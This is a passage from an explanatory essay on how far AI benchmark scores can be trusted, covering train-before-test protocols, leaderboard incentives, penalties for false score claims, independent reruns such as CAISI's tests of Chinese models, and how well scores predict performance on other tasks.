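Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted articles and papers from 2025, which none of the models could have seen in pretraining. For models with pretraining only, the ranking on this measure before any preparation agreed well with the benchmark rankings after it, with a τ of 0.78. The similar benchmark rankings therefore seem to reflect differences that existed before the preparation, rather than an effect of the preparation itself. For models that had also learned to follow instructions, the agreement was weaker, with a τ of only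 0.51.

The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and models of such different sizes are fairly easy to rank. Agreement about the leading systems, which are much closer together, would probably be lower. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks on which training went wrong, for instance by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models.

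The choice of training examples also matters. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of worked problems. Its score on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. A tester's choice of examples could therefore unintentionally favour one model over another.

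Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one solved example. The model first practises on that example until it gives the kind of answer required. It then answers the benchmark's own questions many times, and the training rewards whichever answer it gives most often, without showing it the correct ones. The model did almost as well on the half of the questions it had not practised on, so it had not merely adapted to particular questions.

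Before this preparation, versions of one mathematics model that had received extra reasoning training scored on average 27 points higher than the original. Afterwards, the gap almost vanished. Wang and Heckel conclude that much of the reported progress came from familiarity with the task. The original could catch up with little effort, but a customer who uses the models as they are still gets the full benefit of the 27-point difference. One family of models, which had learned from the answers of a stronger system, kept a lead even after the preparation.

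### Why a ranking may never settle

Equal preparation might also discourage developers from tuning in the first place. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, study this with a game. The tester first announces how much preparation, Δ, it will give every model. Each developer then chooses how much tuning, e, to add. A developer whose model has ability θ gets a score of v(θ, Δ + e), and its payoff is

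reward for its rank − cost of e.

In a Nash equilibrium, no developer can gain by changing only its own choice. Chen and colleagues prove that an ordinary leaderboard, where Δ is zero, often has no such equilibrium.

Suppose two models would score 70 and 69 without tuning. An extra point costs either developer $1 million, and first place is worth $6 million more than second. The weaker developer therefore spends slightly over $1 million to take first place. The stronger one spends a little to take it back, and they keep overtaking each other until the weaker one would have to spend more than $6 million to lead. At that point, the weaker developer does better not to tune at all. The stronger developer then has no reason to tune either, but once it stops, the weaker one can again take first place for slightly over $1 million.

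The proof generalizes this example. Chen and colleagues assume that a more able model needs less tuning to reach any score, and that this advantage doesn't shrink as the score rises, which is another form of the single-crossing condition. If a weaker model were ranked above a stronger one, the stronger model's developer could take the higher place for no more than the weaker one's developer was spending to hold it. Any equilibrium must therefore rank the models correctly. The lowest-ranked developer then gains nothing from tuning, so it does none. The developer just above it can beat an untuned weaker model without tuning, so it does none either, and the same holds all the way up the ranking. The only possible equilibrium is therefore one in which nobody tunes. But if any developer could overtake the one above it for less than the higher rank is worth, it would tune, so in that case no equilibrium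 exists.

An equilibrium therefore exists only if overtaking would cost every developer at least as much as the developer would gain. Preparation by the tester helps because each additional bit of training raises a score less than the one before. If both models in the example have already had so much practice that overtaking costs more than $6 million, neither developer tunes and the stronger model stays first. The result also requires that tuning costs rise at least in proportion to effort and that ties go to the stronger model.

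Chen and colleagues checked the assumptions on five Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. On Winogrande, a test of common sense, one model could have overtaken its neighbour with 18 extra training steps, or 144 examples. After every model had received 3,000 steps of preparation, overtaking would have taken at least 384,668 extra steps. That figure extrapolates a fitted curve to more than a hundred times the observed training, so it is only rough evidence that overtaking becomes very hard.

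Chen and colleagues estimate that if a higher rank is worth as much as 1,000 training steps, about four steps of preparation would deter tuning, even for the pair of models whose order is hardest to preserve. In that estimate, the stronger model gains about three times as much from practice as the weaker one. If both gained equally, the same formula would give about 73 steps, which is still very little.

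The theorem covers only equilibria in which each developer chooses a fixed amount of tuning. Such contests often also have equilibria in which competitors choose the amount at random, and a weaker developer would then sometimes come first. The model also leaves out luck in the scores and assumes that developers know how capable their rivals' models are. The instability it predicts requires a large reward for moving up one place, so a leaderboard whose rewards fall gradually from rank to rank might be stable without any preparation. Such gradual rewards are unlikely at the top because of the coverage that first place receives.

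### Closed systems and agents

Tune-before-test is hard to apply to the systems that most buyers want to compare. The tester has to train each model, and some companies don't easily allow outsiders to train theirs. Zhang and colleagues reply that the companies are at fault, and that the protocol would give them a reason to allow more access. So far, the companies can ignore it. A developer could do the training itself, but outsiders would then have to trust that it had followed the rules. Wang and Heckel's method has the same problem, because it also changes the model.

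Nobody in these studies tested whether the protocol works for agents, which present further problems. Nearly all the benchmarks in Zhang and colleagues' experiment were multiple-choice, and many newer benchmarks have no training data. An agent that repairs software or searches the web would need realistic practice tasks, which cost much more to produce. Its score also depends on the software around the model, which the preparation would not equalize.

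The protocol also measures something different from an ordinary leaderboard. *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (Zhang, 2026) explains that direct scores show which model works best immediately, while scores after training show which adapts best to new data. LM-Harmony, a leaderboard that uses the protocol, is meant for people who plan to train a model on their own data. A company that wants a finished assistant should care more about how the model performs as sold.

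### Committing to give scores less weight

Buyers can discourage tuning without changing the test by giving scores less weight in their decisions. Sensible buyers already discount inflated scores, but Frankel and Kartik show that they should do so even more.

In their example, natural scores and tuning ability are unrelated and vary equally. As before, β is how much a buyer raises its estimate of a system for each published point, and a naive buyer uses a β of 1. A buyer who keeps adjusting β to fit the scores that developers publish in response ends up at 0.68, a fixed point where the buyer's rule is the best response to the scores it produces. The buyer would do better still by committing in advance to a β of about 0.59.

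| Weight on each published point | Error from tuning | Error from using the wrong weight | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

The errors in the table are average squared errors, scaled so that ignoring the scores gives 1. The naive buyer does no better than that. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 hardly affects how well the buyer interprets the existing scores, because 0.68 is the best weight for them. But even a small reduction discourages tuning, which makes the scores more informative. A buyer who goes much below 0.59 loses more information than it gains.

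The buyer must be able to commit to the weight it announces. If developers believe an announced weight of 0.59, they tune less, and the resulting scores justify a weight of 0.74. Once the scores are in, the buyer is tempted to use the higher weight. If developers expect that, they tune more and the benefit disappears. A government department could commit itself by publishing the formula it will use to award a contract.

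Competing buyers can't easily do this alone. Suppose a hundred equally important buyers all use a weight of 0.68, and one of them switches to 0.59. The average weight falls by less than 0.001, so developers tune almost exactly as much as before. The buyer who switched now misreads the scores, and its error rises from 0.32 to 0.33. If all hundred had switched, each buyer's error would have fallen to 0.29. Frankel and Kartik make the same point about banks that use credit scores and colleges that use admission tests. They suggest that government intervention could help, and that a company with as much market power as Google could act alone.

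A buyer who values tuning ability enough, perhaps because it wants a model adapted to a single narrow task, should instead put more weight on published scores than at the fixed point. In the same example, this holds when the buyer gives tuning ability more than about 38% of the importance and the natural score the rest. It can also hold for a buyer who wants to encourage the work behind the scores.

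### Giving some questions more weight

If developers are going to train for a benchmark anyway, its designer can at least reward work that is worth doing. Most benchmarks count every question equally. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, derive better weights from a model in which a developer divides its effort between kinds of training and dislikes risk. For a single question, the best weight is

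v = xw / (x + rs),

where w is the value to society of better performance on it, x is how much performance improves for a given cost, s is the variance of the result, and r is how much the developer dislikes risk.

Suppose two questions have the same value, w = 1, and r is also 1. One is easy to improve and gives steady results, with x = 4 and s = 1, so its weight is 0.8. The other is hard to improve and erratic, with x = 1 and s = 4, so its weight is 0.2. A large reward for the erratic question would mostly expose the developer to luck. With many questions, the formula becomes

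v = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw,

where v and w are now lists with one entry per question. The matrix M records how far work on one question also improves others, and Σ records how their random errors vary together.

Haupt and colleagues made rough estimates of these quantities for a collection of benchmarks including MMLU and HellaSwag. They estimated value from a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they wanted AI to automate and where they wanted to stay involved. They found that few questions tested the activities workers most wanted improved, and that the mathematics benchmarks did especially badly on this measure. Training on examples of good answers was the cheapest way to improve performance on about half the questions, while more pretraining was the cheapest for only 14%. Equal weighting may therefore steer developers towards training on examples.

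Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that the survey leaves out consumers, students, scientific users and safety. A different measure of value could change which questions look worthwhile. They estimated the cost of improvement from versions of a model with 4 billion parameters, and the variance from repeated training runs of a model about a tenth that size. Larger systems may behave differently. The estimates were too incomplete to calculate the best weights, so the researchers could identify questions that look poor but not exactly how much each question should count.

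A more serious problem arises when developers can tune to the benchmark, because the model treats every gain on a question as a real improvement and gives more weight to questions that are easier to improve. Some of those questions are easy because a developer can raise the score without making the system more capable. Unless the designer can identify them and reduce their w, the formula will increase the reward for tuning.

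## Outside checks and penalties for false claims

A well-designed test can discourage tuning, but a developer can still misreport its score. Even a signal this easy to fake can stay honest if outsiders check some claims and punish false ones.

Suppose a false claim gains a developer G, outsiders detect it with probability p, and being caught costs the developer L in total. Lying doesn't pay if

p × L > G.

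If the gain is 50 and the chance of detection is 0.25, the loss has to be above 200. This loss includes anything the developer has to give back, so if detection cancels the gain of 50, a further penalty of just over 150 is enough. If outsiders detect only one false claim in a hundred, the loss has to be above 5,000.

Very large penalties can deter honest developers, because checks can go wrong. Suppose an honest claim is also worth 50, and outsiders wrongly accuse 5% of honest developers. If the loss from an accusation exceeds 50 ÷ 0.05 = 1,000, honest developers stop publishing scores too. The loss therefore has to be between 200 and 1,000, and more accurate checks widen that range at both ends.

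A developer also can't lose more than it has. A fine of 2,000 deters a start-up worth 100 no more than a fine of 200 does. If the chance of detection is 0.25, no fine will deter that start-up from a lie worth more than 25.

### Paper wasps with painted faces

Females of the paper wasp *Polistes dominulus* have black markings on their faces, and those with more broken-up patterns tend to be better fighters. Producing the markings places no obvious burden on a wasp, which makes it puzzling that weak wasps don't all have impressive faces. In *A socially enforced signal of quality in a paper wasp*, Tibbetts and Dale (2004) altered the faces of some wasps and staged contests between strangers. Dominant wasps were considerably more aggressive toward subordinates with altered faces than toward those given a sham treatment.

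In *Social Punishment of Dishonest Signalers Caused by Mismatch between Signal and Behavior*, Tibbetts and Izzo (2010) varied wasps' appearance and behaviour separately to find out how other wasps recognize a dishonest signal. They painted some queens to look like the top quarter of the population, and put the same paint on others without changing their pattern. They also gave some queens a hormone-like chemical that makes wasps behave more dominantly, and gave the rest only the solvent. Each queen then spent two hours with an untreated stranger of almost the same weight. An observer who didn't know the treatments counted the mounts, bites and grapples on video. The experiment had 81 trials, about 20 for each combination of paint and chemical treatment.

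| | Ordinary behaviour | More dominant behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Original face | Little aggression, stable ranks | Little aggression, but often no settled rank |
| Stronger-looking face | Significantly more aggression, less stable ranks | Little aggression, stable ranks |

Wasps that both looked and acted strong did not attract extra attacks, so rivals were reacting to the mismatch between appearance and behaviour, not to the paint or a strong face. The experiment doesn't show that punishment is the only thing that keeps the markings honest. *Geographic Variation in the Status Signals of Polistes dominulus Paper Wasps* reports that the markings vary a lot between populations and are less broken in wasps with parasites, so they may partly depend on health.

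Punishing a bluffer takes effort, but Tibbetts and Izzo suggest that wasps do it out of self-interest. If a rival looks strong but acts weak, a wasp that keeps fighting can gain a higher rank than one that trusts the rival's facial markings. Wasps rely on the markings in short contests over something of little value, and test each other when more is at stake. A company might sensibly do the same, relying on published scores for a cheap subscription and running a trial before signing a large contract. Competing developers also have a selfish reason to expose a rival's inflated score.

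The severity of the punishment also matters. In *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, Clark and Kimbrough (2017) built a simulation inspired by the wasps, with 3,000 agents in three classes of strength, 85% of them dishonest at the start. Losers of a fight forfeited more resources if they had signalled falsely. In the standard version, a winner from the weakest class took 25% of an honest loser's resources and 50% of a dishonest one's. Severe punishment eventually eliminated deception, but somewhat milder punishment left some.

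### Why some exaggeration survives

The penalty condition treats a claim as either true or false, but a developer can also exaggerate a little. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models a sender whose cost of lying rises ever faster with the size of the lie. The cost might come from random audits with penalties, the work of falsifying records, or a dislike of lying.

Suppose each point of quality that buyers credit a developer with is worth 1 to it, and the expected penalty for overstating its score by e points is e²/20. The first point of exaggeration costs only 0.05, the tenth costs 0.95 and the eleventh costs 1.05. A developer will therefore add ten points, and buyers who understand this will subtract ten. (Developers at the very bottom of the scale exaggerate less.)

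Buyers are not fooled on average, but developers still face expected penalties for exaggerating. A developer that stopped exaggerating alone would be worse off, because buyers would assume that its true score of 70 was a 60 with ten points added. It would avoid an expected penalty of 5 but lose 10 in reputation.

Doubling the penalty halves the exaggeration to five points. Claims approach the truth as penalties grow without limit, and become extremely inflated as penalties shrink towards zero. Under the original penalty, developers with true scores above about 90 can't add ten points to a score that stops at 100, so they all claim 100. Kartik proves that some senders share the highest claims in this way however strong the penalty is, so some information about the top scorers is always lost.

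Every developer in this example faces the same penalties. If some have less to lose or are harder to catch, they will exaggerate more. Buyers then can't tell how much to subtract from each score, which is the problem in Frankel and Kartik's model.

### How often anyone checks a score

The chance of detecting a false score depends first on whether anyone else runs the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected 101,955 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party, so there was no score from another party to compare.

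That party was usually an outsider. The developer was the only source of scores for 15.1% of the combinations on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. These shares probably understate how much buyers depend on developers, because much of the collection comes from public leaderboards and testing software, while buyers often see launch announcements first. But outsiders check famous models far more often than obscure ones. For GPT-5, the collection has 213 results from 19 organizations, and only 13% of those results came from OpenAI.

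In 94 of the 181 cases where at least two organizations had reported the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than 5%. GPT-5's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Some of these differences may come from comparing two different tests, because the software that matches differently spelled names was right for only 77.4% of benchmarks in a manual check.

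Even a real difference seldom proves that anyone lied, because few reports give enough detail to repeat the test. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one of two basic settings, the temperature (how much randomness goes into the model's answers) and the maximum length of an answer. For 180 combinations that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the developers gave none of the basic settings, and the outsiders gave 16.6% of them on average. When nobody can reproduce a developer's score, the developer can therefore blame the settings, and that explanation may well be correct.

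Technical reports show a similar pattern. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined a random sample of 40 reports, published since 2020, on models with downloadable weights. Only eight included any evaluation by a third party. In eight, the developers reran rival models under the same conditions as their own, while in 22 they copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports. Language models classified the reports and no person has checked the results, though two of the models mostly agreed on these questions. The sample leaves out models without a linked paper, which are probably the least well documented, and it doesn't cover closed models.

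### What reruns have found

When outsiders repeat a developer's test, they often get about the same score. Epoch AI compared published and independent scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, for one leading model from each of eight developers. None of the differences was statistically significant. The seven published scores that came from developers averaged about 1 point higher than Epoch AI's. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had the largest difference in that direction, with a published score of 69.8% and an Epoch AI score of 67%.

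This is good evidence against large, systematic lies about GPQA Diamond, but such a check would usually miss a small one. Epoch AI's scores had standard errors of 2 to 3 points. With a standard error of 2.7 points, the check would have about a 20% chance of finding a significant difference if a developer overstated its score by 3 points, and about an 84% chance if it overstated by 8. If each point is worth 5 units to the developer, the loss from being caught must exceed 75 units to deter the small lie, but only 48 to deter the large one.

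A rerun also can't detect tuning to the test, because a model that has memorized the answers or been trained on similar questions will score just as well when an outsider asks the same questions.

Larger gaps between claims and reruns often come from different test settings. In December 2024, OpenAI said that its o3 model had solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, when no other model could solve more than about 2%. After o3's release the following April, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%, according to *Nobody's Perfect*. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* explains that the first figure probably came from a version that used more computing power than the one OpenAI released. OpenAI's chief research officer had mentioned "aggressive test-time compute settings" when announcing the score. The claim may have been accurate for that version, which customers couldn't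 buy.

Two careful testers can also get different scores for the same model. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the software around the model affects the score, and that the choice of company that hosts the model has an especially large effect.

An outsider has to add tests that the developer didn't choose to detect tuning. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and first reproduced the company's score on GPQA Diamond, to rule out mistakes in its own setup. It then ran nine benchmarks that it had committed to in advance.

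By DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. By CAISI's, it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI found a similar pattern in July with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. These are some of CAISI's scores:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (public) | 90% | 91% | 91% |
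| OTIS-AIME 2025, mathematics (public) | 97% | 99% | 92% |
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 74% | 75% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive Diamond, hacking (public) | 32% | 39% | 46% |
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language (not public) | 44% | 42% | 60% |

Both Chinese models match or beat Opus 4.6 on science and mathematics questions but fall well behind on PortBench, which no developer could have practised on. Tuning would produce this pattern, but so would a real weakness in long programming and hacking tasks. The models also trail on CTF-Archive Diamond, which is public, and this suggests that a real weakness is at least part of the explanation. CAISI is an American agency comparing American models with Chinese ones, so it may have an interest in the result. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't have chosen them by their results, but outsiders can't inspect PortBench.

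Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reproduced the two company scores it checked, on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test. But the coding claim did not hold up on PortBench, a new test, where CAISI measured 41.7% for GLM-5.2 and 60.7% for Opus 4.8. The gap is about three times the standard error of the difference, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

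### What a developer loses when it is caught

Loss of reputation should be the main penalty, because a developer wants buyers to believe its later scores. Suppose being believed is worth 50 to the developer at each launch, and outsiders detect a false claim a quarter of the time. If buyers then ignore the developer's scores at the next five launches, it loses 250. The expected loss from lying is therefore 62.5, which is more than the 50 gained and enough to deter the lie. If buyers ignore its scores at only the next three launches, the expected loss is 37.5, which is too small to deter it. A start-up that expects to be sold after one launch has even less to lose.

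There is little evidence on how large the real loss is. OpenAI drew critical press coverage over the o3 result, as Meta did over the Llama 4 affair, but that coverage may not have reduced sales. Delay also favours the developer. Four months passed between OpenAI's claim and Epoch AI's test, and newer rivals displace frontier systems so quickly that a correction can easily arrive after a system has made most of its money.

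Legal penalties exist too, but so far they have mostly concerned claims other than benchmark scores. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, announced a settlement with Workado, a company that had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing found that the tool was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose text, barely better than chance. The settlement required Workado to have evidence for any future accuracy claims and to notify its customers, but it did not include a fine.

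The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, has brought similar cases. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay $225,000 and $175,000 for false claims about their use of AI. With a 0.25 chance of detection, a fine the size of Delphia's would deter only lies worth less than about $56,000, far less than the value of a large AI contract. Criminal charges are a stronger deterrent. In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with misleading investors who had put in more than $42 million. They alleged that he had said AI was making purchases that workers were completing by hand.

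None of these cases concerned a language model's score on a public benchmark, but an FTC case from December 2024 comes closer. IntelliVision had claimed that its face-recognition software was among the most accurate on the market. As evidence that this was false, the FTC noted in its complaint that the company's algorithms did not rank among the top 100 in independent tests by the US standards institute.

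A tuned benchmark score is harder to attack in court because it is usually true. The model did get, say, 80% of the questions right, but the score misleads buyers into thinking it will do as well on their own work. The Workado case suggests that the truth of a score might not be a complete defence. According to the FTC, Workado's tool was trained to classify academic writing, but the company sold it for text in general. A regulator could make a similar argument against a developer that tuned its model to a benchmark and advertised the score as proof of general ability. The regulator would have to show what buyers took the score to mean, which is difficult when experts disagree about what it means.

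### Free trials and unreleased systems

Buyers don't need a court if they can try the product before paying much for it. Offering a free trial can itself be a signal. Suppose a trial costs a developer 3, and a satisfied customer then pays 10. If an able system satisfies 90% of customers, its developer makes 9 − 3 = 6 per trial on average. If a weak system satisfies 20%, its developer makes 2 − 3 = −1 and is better off not offering trials. A trial costs both developers the same, but only the developer of the able system recovers that cost on average.

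Public access to a model also lets outsiders check its developer's claims, and downloadable weights give the developer less control over the test. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 only 22 days after the model's release. It had downloaded the weights and run them on its own servers, so Z.ai never saw the PortBench questions. The company also couldn't replace the model with a better one during the test or withdraw it after a bad result. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the public tests on the same weights years later.

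CAISI tested the model's weights and warns that Z.ai's own service might give different results. The mathematics scores were also 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplies. A buyer who downloads the model and writes their own prompts may therefore get worse results, even though the published score is genuine.

Outsiders have almost no chance of detecting a false score for a model until its public release, and may have none afterwards if the developer releases a different version. Epoch AI's score of 10% for the public o3 didn't prove that OpenAI's 25% was wrong, because the two tested different versions. A developer can also announce a score for an internal model and never release it. Receivers can check a published proof without access to the model that produced it, but a benchmark score from an unreleased model is close to cheap talk unless the developer lets an outsider run the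 test.

### Who pays the evaluator

An outsider with early access can check a score before launch, but often depends on the developer for that access and sometimes for money, as when OpenAI funded FrontierMath. In finance, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 crisis, and companies still pay the large accounting firms that audit them.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) explores this problem in a simulated market. Language models play the developers, funders and a regulator for 40 rounds, while customers follow fixed rules. In one version, the evaluator is a company that earns money from the developers it tests. Developers can pay for up to ten attempts per round and keep the best score. Paying also gives them early information about how new benchmarks award points.

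In two pairs of runs with and without these arrangements, paying the evaluator widened the gap between published scores and customer satisfaction by 0.011 and 0.008. The effect is small in a market where most capabilities start between 0.25 and 0.55, and Dave and colleagues say that two runs can indicate its direction but not its size. The wider gap is unsurprising because developers could keep their best score. The simulated evaluator sells advantages openly and scores each attempt by the same rules, so the runs don't test the usual fears that paid evaluators will grade their customers leniently or keep quiet about bad results.

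Changing who pays could reduce that danger. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes non-profit auditors funded by developers, governments and donors, so that no auditor depends on a single funder. Developers would have no seats on the auditors' boards. An auditor would commit in advance to publishing its results when the model launches. If a developer wanted its model tested with the developer's own software, the auditor would report that score next to one from a standard setup. Under this arrangement, an auditor would have published both figures for o3 on the same day.

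Under the penalty condition, the auditor's advance commitment to publish matters more than its mix of funders. An auditor that can drop an embarrassing result at the developer's request cannot be relied on to expose false claims, whoever funds it. But the commitment covers only the current launch. The developer can still refuse to give the same auditor early access to its next model, unless a law or a long-term contract guarantees it.

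## How well published scores have predicted performance elsewhere

An auditor can confirm that a score is genuine, but a buyer also needs to know how well it predicts performance on other tasks. So far, published scores have predicted broad rankings fairly well but levels of performance poorly. How well they predict fitness for a particular job depends a lot on the job.

### New images for old classifiers

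The most reassuring evidence comes from image recognition. Researchers had competed on ImageNet for years, so by 2019 many suspected that their programs had become good at its particular test images rather than at recognizing images in general. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), by Benjamin Recht and colleagues, tested programs on new images collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the programs hardly changed. The best programs also tended to lose slightly less than the others, although they would be expected to lose more if their lead came from tuning to the original test images.

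Logan Engstrom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that most of the fall in accuracy arose because Recht's team had unintentionally selected slightly harder images.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues studied more than a hundred Kaggle contests in a similar way, comparing the scores contestants could see during each contest with their final scores. The two were usually close, and there was little sign that contestants had tuned to the data behind the earlier scores.

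Rankings have even carried over to very different images. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes ImageNot, a set of noisy web images that resembles ImageNet only in size. When researchers trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era from scratch on ImageNot, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, although their accuracy figures did not carry over.

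Conditions on ImageNet were unusually favourable to stable rankings, though, because everybody trained on the same images and by convention kept the test images out of training. Language model developers choose their own training data, usually keep the details secret, and may pick up leaked test questions from the web. Training data can therefore differ enough between models to change their ranking, as seems to have happened on GSM8K, where some model families lost points on new problems and others did not.

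A more recent comparison looks less reassuring than ImageNet. Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers, has extended SWE-bench Verified with tasks that it keeps to itself. It lists both scores for five models:

| Model | Original benchmark | Extended benchmark | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 95.9% | 78.7% | −17.2 |
| Opus 5 | 93.5% | 82.0% | −11.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 88.5% | 63.3% | −25.2 |
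| Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 67.3% | −15.5 |
| Grok 4.5 | 81.7% | 70.7% | −11.0 |

Fable 5 and Opus 5 beat the other three models on both versions, so the original scores identified the two strongest systems. But the order within each group reversed, and Opus 4.8 fell from third place to last. One model lost 25 points and another lost 11. The new tasks may be harder, which would explain a general fall but would not so easily explain that difference. Mercor has a commercial interest in doubts about public benchmarks. Five models are also too few to show how often such reversals happen.

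### Benchmarks that developers publicize

If developers tune mainly to the benchmarks they advertise, their systems should look more able on those than on others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested this with a method that places systems and benchmarks on a single scale. It assumes that

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

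To test for tuning, they compared nine publicized benchmarks with ten others, counting a benchmark as publicized if any of eight large developers had ever reported a score on it. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be about equally hard. They estimated every model's capability separately from each group, with one benchmark included in both to put the estimates on the same scale, and repeated this with a different shared benchmark each time.

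On average, models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the publicized benchmarks. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the difference equals two to three months of progress. To test whether chance could explain the gap, Ho and colleagues divided the benchmarks at random 100 times for each shared benchmark. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. They therefore found no statistically significant evidence of tuning or selective reporting.

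That is far from showing that developers do not tune. Ho and colleagues give no confidence interval, but a rough one can be calculated from the average p-value. If the test was two-sided and chance differences follow a bell curve, the standard error is about 0.1 and the 95% interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.31. The upper end corresponds to more than six months of progress. If the true difference were 0.2, the test would have given a significant result only about half the time. Even a difference of 0.12 units matters among the ten best models, which were within about 0.2 units of each other.

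The design would also miss inflation that all models share. If every model gained ten points on every publicized benchmark, the method would mostly lower its difficulty estimates for those benchmarks and hardly change its capability estimates, because it derives both from the same scores. An average over all models would also not reveal one developer that tuned much more than the rest. Practice on a common format could raise scores in both groups of benchmarks. The study therefore makes a large average advantage on publicized benchmarks unlikely, but it provides little evidence about overall score inflation or any particular developer. Google DeepMind funded the work and employs two of the researchers, so it has some interest in the result.

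The same estimates did predict one other measure quite well. The evaluation group METR measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a person. Ho and colleagues related capability to time horizon for about 60% of the models that had both, then predicted the time horizons of the rest. The predictions accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The median for 18 single benchmarks was 62%, and SWE-bench Verified did worse than assigning every model the average. A buyer who wants a general idea of a system's ability should therefore look at many benchmarks together.

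### One factor behind many benchmarks

Combining benchmarks works because systems that do well on one tend to do well on the rest. Statisticians describe this pattern with a common factor, a single hidden number for each system that reproduces as much of its set of scores as possible. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks studied and found that a closely related measure, the first principal component, accounted for 79% of the variation in scores.

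Other researchers have found similar results. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the figure at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts it at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes an earlier study that found 66%. The methods differ, so the exact percentages are not comparable.

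The common factor is useful for prediction. Zhu took four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use, and predicted models' scores on each from their average score on the other eleven. The predictions accounted for 77% of the variation. Using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81%.

However, tuning could also produce a common factor. Suppose that ability has a variance of 100 across systems and that luck adds a variance of 50 on each benchmark. The correlation between two benchmarks is then 100 ÷ 150, or 0.67. Now suppose that some developers tune much harder than others, that each developer tunes equally hard to every benchmark, and that this adds a variance of 100. The correlation rises to 200 ÷ 250, or 0.80, but ability now accounts for only 40% of the variation in each score, down from 67%.

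Zhu found an average rank correlation of 0.79, which isn't enough on its own to distinguish the two cases. Release dates aren't enough either. They account for about half of the variation in Zhu's main factor, but that could be because newer systems are more able, because developers have prepared them better for tests, or both. After Zhu removed the part of each score that release date predicts, the main factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty range for that fall includes zero.

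The best evidence that much of the factor is real comes from the train-before-test experiments, in which benchmarks agreed more after every model had received the same preparation. If unequal tuning had produced most of the agreement, equal preparation should have weakened it. But those experiments covered small, openly available models, so they don't show how much of the factor is real among today's leading systems.

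Zhu also cites a price index built from benchmark scores. When its maker removed the benchmarks flagged for contamination, the ranking of models barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.998), but the index moved by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. Contamination can apparently distort estimates of how fast AI is improving while barely changing the order of the models.

A single factor also hides differences that matter for particular jobs. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images. Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Either specialization or tuning to the benchmark could explain this. A company choosing a model for programming should use coding scores if Claude models are better at programming in general, but the overall average is a safer guide if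 they are only better at SWE-bench.

### Paid freelance projects

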